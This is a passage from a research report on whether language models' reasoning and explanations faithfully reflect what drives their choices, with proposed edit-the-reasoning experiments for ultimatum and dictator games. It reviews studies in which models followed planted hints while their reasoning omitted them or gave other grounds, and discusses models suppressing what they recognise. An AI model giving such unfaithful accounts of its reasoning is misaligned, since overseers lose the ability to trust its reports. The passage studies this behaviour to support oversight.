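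No published study appears to have edited a model's reasoning text in a dictator, ultimatum or trust game.

### An edit for the ultimatum game

Suppose the prompt for a $10 ultimatum game includes the rule that the responder may refuse. The model writes, "The responder may refuse, and then we would both get nothing," and offers $5. A researcher could replace that sentence with "The responder must accept" and leave the rules in the prompt unchanged. Unlike the inserted sentences about Einstein or price wars, this one doesn't recommend a choice.

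The researcher should use only replies that mention refusal before any amount, and correct any earlier sentence that also mentions refusal. Everything after the edited sentence should be deleted, because it may already name an amount, as in "so I will offer $5". The model then names an amount immediately, perhaps a hundred times for each reply. This works only if the researcher can change the model's reasoning text, which rules out models whose providers withhold it.

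The comparison needs three other versions. The first keeps the original sentence, to measure how much offers vary from run to run. The second rewords it without changing the meaning, and the third replaces it with an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the banknotes. The table assumes an average offer of $5 after the original sentence.

| Offer after "The responder must accept" | What it would show | What it would leave open |
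|---|---|---|
| Falls to $0 or $1 | The statement about refusal kept the offer up | Whether the risk of refusal also matters when the model doesn't write about it |
| Falls to about $3 | The statement influenced the offer | Whether the model now cares less about refusal or has recalled the usual dictator gift |
| Stays at $5 | The offer did not need the statement | Whether it depends on the rule in the prompt, on fairness or on half as a focal point |
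| Rises | The statement influenced the offer, but not as the reason implies | Why a powerless responder gets more |
| Changes just as much after the irrelevant detail | Disturbing the text was enough to change the offer | Whether refusal matters at all |

A rise is a real possibility, because half of the models that Polachek and colleagues tested gave more when the recipient had no veto.

If the offer stays at $5 when only the text changes, the next step is to change the rule in the prompt as well, so that neither allows a refusal. If the offer then drops to $1, the stated reason is faithful because the model responds to the risk of refusal, but it gets that risk from the prompt and the sentence has no influence of its own. If the offer still stays at $5, the risk of refusal isn't needed to explain it. Fairness or a focal point would be enough, although the risk might still be a second sufficient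 motive.

A second round could let the model continue reasoning before it makes an offer, as Lanham and colleagues did after inserting a mistake. The model might then write that the rules do allow a refusal, and return to $5. This shows that the model checked its text against the prompt, so the researcher should count such a reply separately from one that accepts the false statement and still offers $5. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids such corrections by deleting everything after the corrupted step. It also uses only reasoning that originally led to a correct answer, a filter with no equivalent for offers.

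### Influences planted in the prompt

Editing the reasoning text tests reasons that the model wrote down. To find influences that it leaves out, researchers can add one, as Turpin and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Lanham and colleagues report that the prompt in that study contained sample questions favouring a particular answer, and that the model's answers followed this bias while its reasoning gave other grounds for them.

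In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues adapted the test to models trained to reason. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so longer reasoning does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

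Young repeated the test with 12 models whose trained parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%, and hints that invited them to agree with someone's opinion at 53.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

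These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about someone's opinion, the three methods agreed little more than they would by chance. A reply can mention a professor's suggestion without making clear whether the suggestion changed the answer.

The results also depend on which text the researcher reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they recognise, though an answer may also leave out a hint just to be brief. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8% of cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Similarly, a short reason next to an offer in a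 game could easily omit an influence that the reasoning text mentions.

*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may produce one obviously bad step, or may work gradually by slightly biasing many steps that each look reasonable. A researcher can tell which by restarting the reasoning from different sentences and seeing where the answers begin to shift.

### Planted influences in games

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told a model in a two-player, 20-round public goods game either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. When GPT-4o was told it was playing itself, it contributed on average 2.3 points less out of 10 if both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, and 3.0 points more if both had instructions to maximise their own payoff.

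The models had to give their reasoning before each contribution. Long and Teplica replaced all model names in this text with "the other player" and scored how cooperative it sounded, but didn't count how often the models cited the opponent's identity as a reason. In a second experiment, they reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasoning. The two differences shrank to about −0.5 and +0.1 points, but the missing reasoning may not be the cause, because the other changes were made at the same time.

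Henry came close to a planted-influence test in the dictator game when she asked the model directly whether the millionaire's wealth had mattered. But no published study appears to have planted an irrelevant cue in a dictator, ultimatum or trust game and counted how often the reasoning text mentions it.

Several cues in existing prompts could be used to test for influences that models don't mention. Wang and colleagues opened each dictator game with the message "Hi, let's play a game". Running the games without that greeting would show whether the word "game" affects gifts that a model attributes to fairness. Zhang and colleagues changed gifts by adding the word "selfish" to the prompt, but they allowed only a number in reply, so they couldn't check whether the model would mention the word in its reasons.

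Counting the replies that leave out a real influence would be harder for offers than for quiz answers. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor suggested $3, and the number of replies offering $3 rises from 10 in 100 to 35 in 100. If the suggestion only adds offers of $3, it accounts for about 25 of those 35 replies, but there is no way to tell which ones. The other 10 could leave out the professor and still give an accurate reason. The problem is milder for quizzes because a model rarely picks a particular wrong answer without a hint.

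### Accurate reports of trained-in weights

The results on hints concern what models mention unprompted. Models do better in some experiments that ask them directly how they decide. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. One character chose between condos, for example, and another between refrigerators. Each had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and 100 for features such as natural light or ceiling height, and always picked the option with the higher weighted total:

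score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₅ × feature₅

The training examples showed the models choices but not the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had learned. In separate conversations, where the models could not see those choices, the researchers asked how heavily they weighted each feature. Because the weights were random, the models also could not infer them from common sense about condos.

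The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Versions without the training scored close to zero. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights, so they were informative but had large errors. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples.

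The extra training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Here common sense may explain part of the match, since a model that assumes people like large condos could use that assumption both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models observe their own processing. Training a model to choose in a certain way may simply teach it to describe itself as choosing that way.

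A researcher could apply the same procedure to the dictator game by training characters with different weights on guilt, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Under the inequality-aversion function, the character with the lower weight gives nothing in the ordinary game and the other gives half, but both give $2.50 when the experimenter triples the gift. If the model could report those weights without having seen them, general talk about fairness would not explain its success.

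### Explanations that help predict altered cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do when the question changes. It used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions. In most questions, the model read a short profile and made a judgment about it, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The second profile in each pair differed from the first in at most two features.

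Five other models acted as observers. They saw the first answer and predicted the second, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. This percentage ranged from 11% to about 37% across the 18 models. Using the reasoning text instead of the explanation led to the same conclusion. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using both people and models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

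Mayne and colleagues call this gain a measure of faithfulness, but in this report's terms it shows that explanations are predictive. They also made a comparison that bears on whether the models know something about themselves, replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. A model's own explanation was consistently better, so it seems to contain some private information, but explanations from other models that had seen only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the gain.

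Some explanations, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's, misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, so its choice depended on something this general-sounding principle left out.

### How far these results apply to splits

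The dilemmas are the questions in Mayne and colleagues' study most like a money game, because they have no correct answer and invite the model to cite a principle. The gain was smallest for these dilemmas, averaging 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. This is a reason to expect less from an explanation like "an equal split is fair" than from an explanation of a diagnosis. However, the result comes from only one set of dilemmas, and a principle has more precise consequences in a game with payoffs, which an observer could check.

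Evidence from the editing tests is mixed. Lanham and colleagues found that a model relied least on its reasoning text when the question was easy, and dividing $10 in half is very easy. Yet the models in Hao and colleagues' experiment named Einstein almost every time until the researchers inserted text telling them not to. The text can therefore change a habitual answer, at least when it contains a decision. It is still unknown whether changing a belief about refusals in the text would also change a habitual offer of $5.

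Plunkett and colleagues' weights resemble those economists use for envy and guilt, so their result is more relevant to games than the quizzes are. But their characters applied the same weights to every choice of a given kind. Cook and colleagues found that most models offered less in a currency sale or a rent reduction than in a dictator game with the same payoffs. A model could therefore accurately report the weight it gives equality in one of these stories, and that weight could still be a poor predictor of its offer in another.
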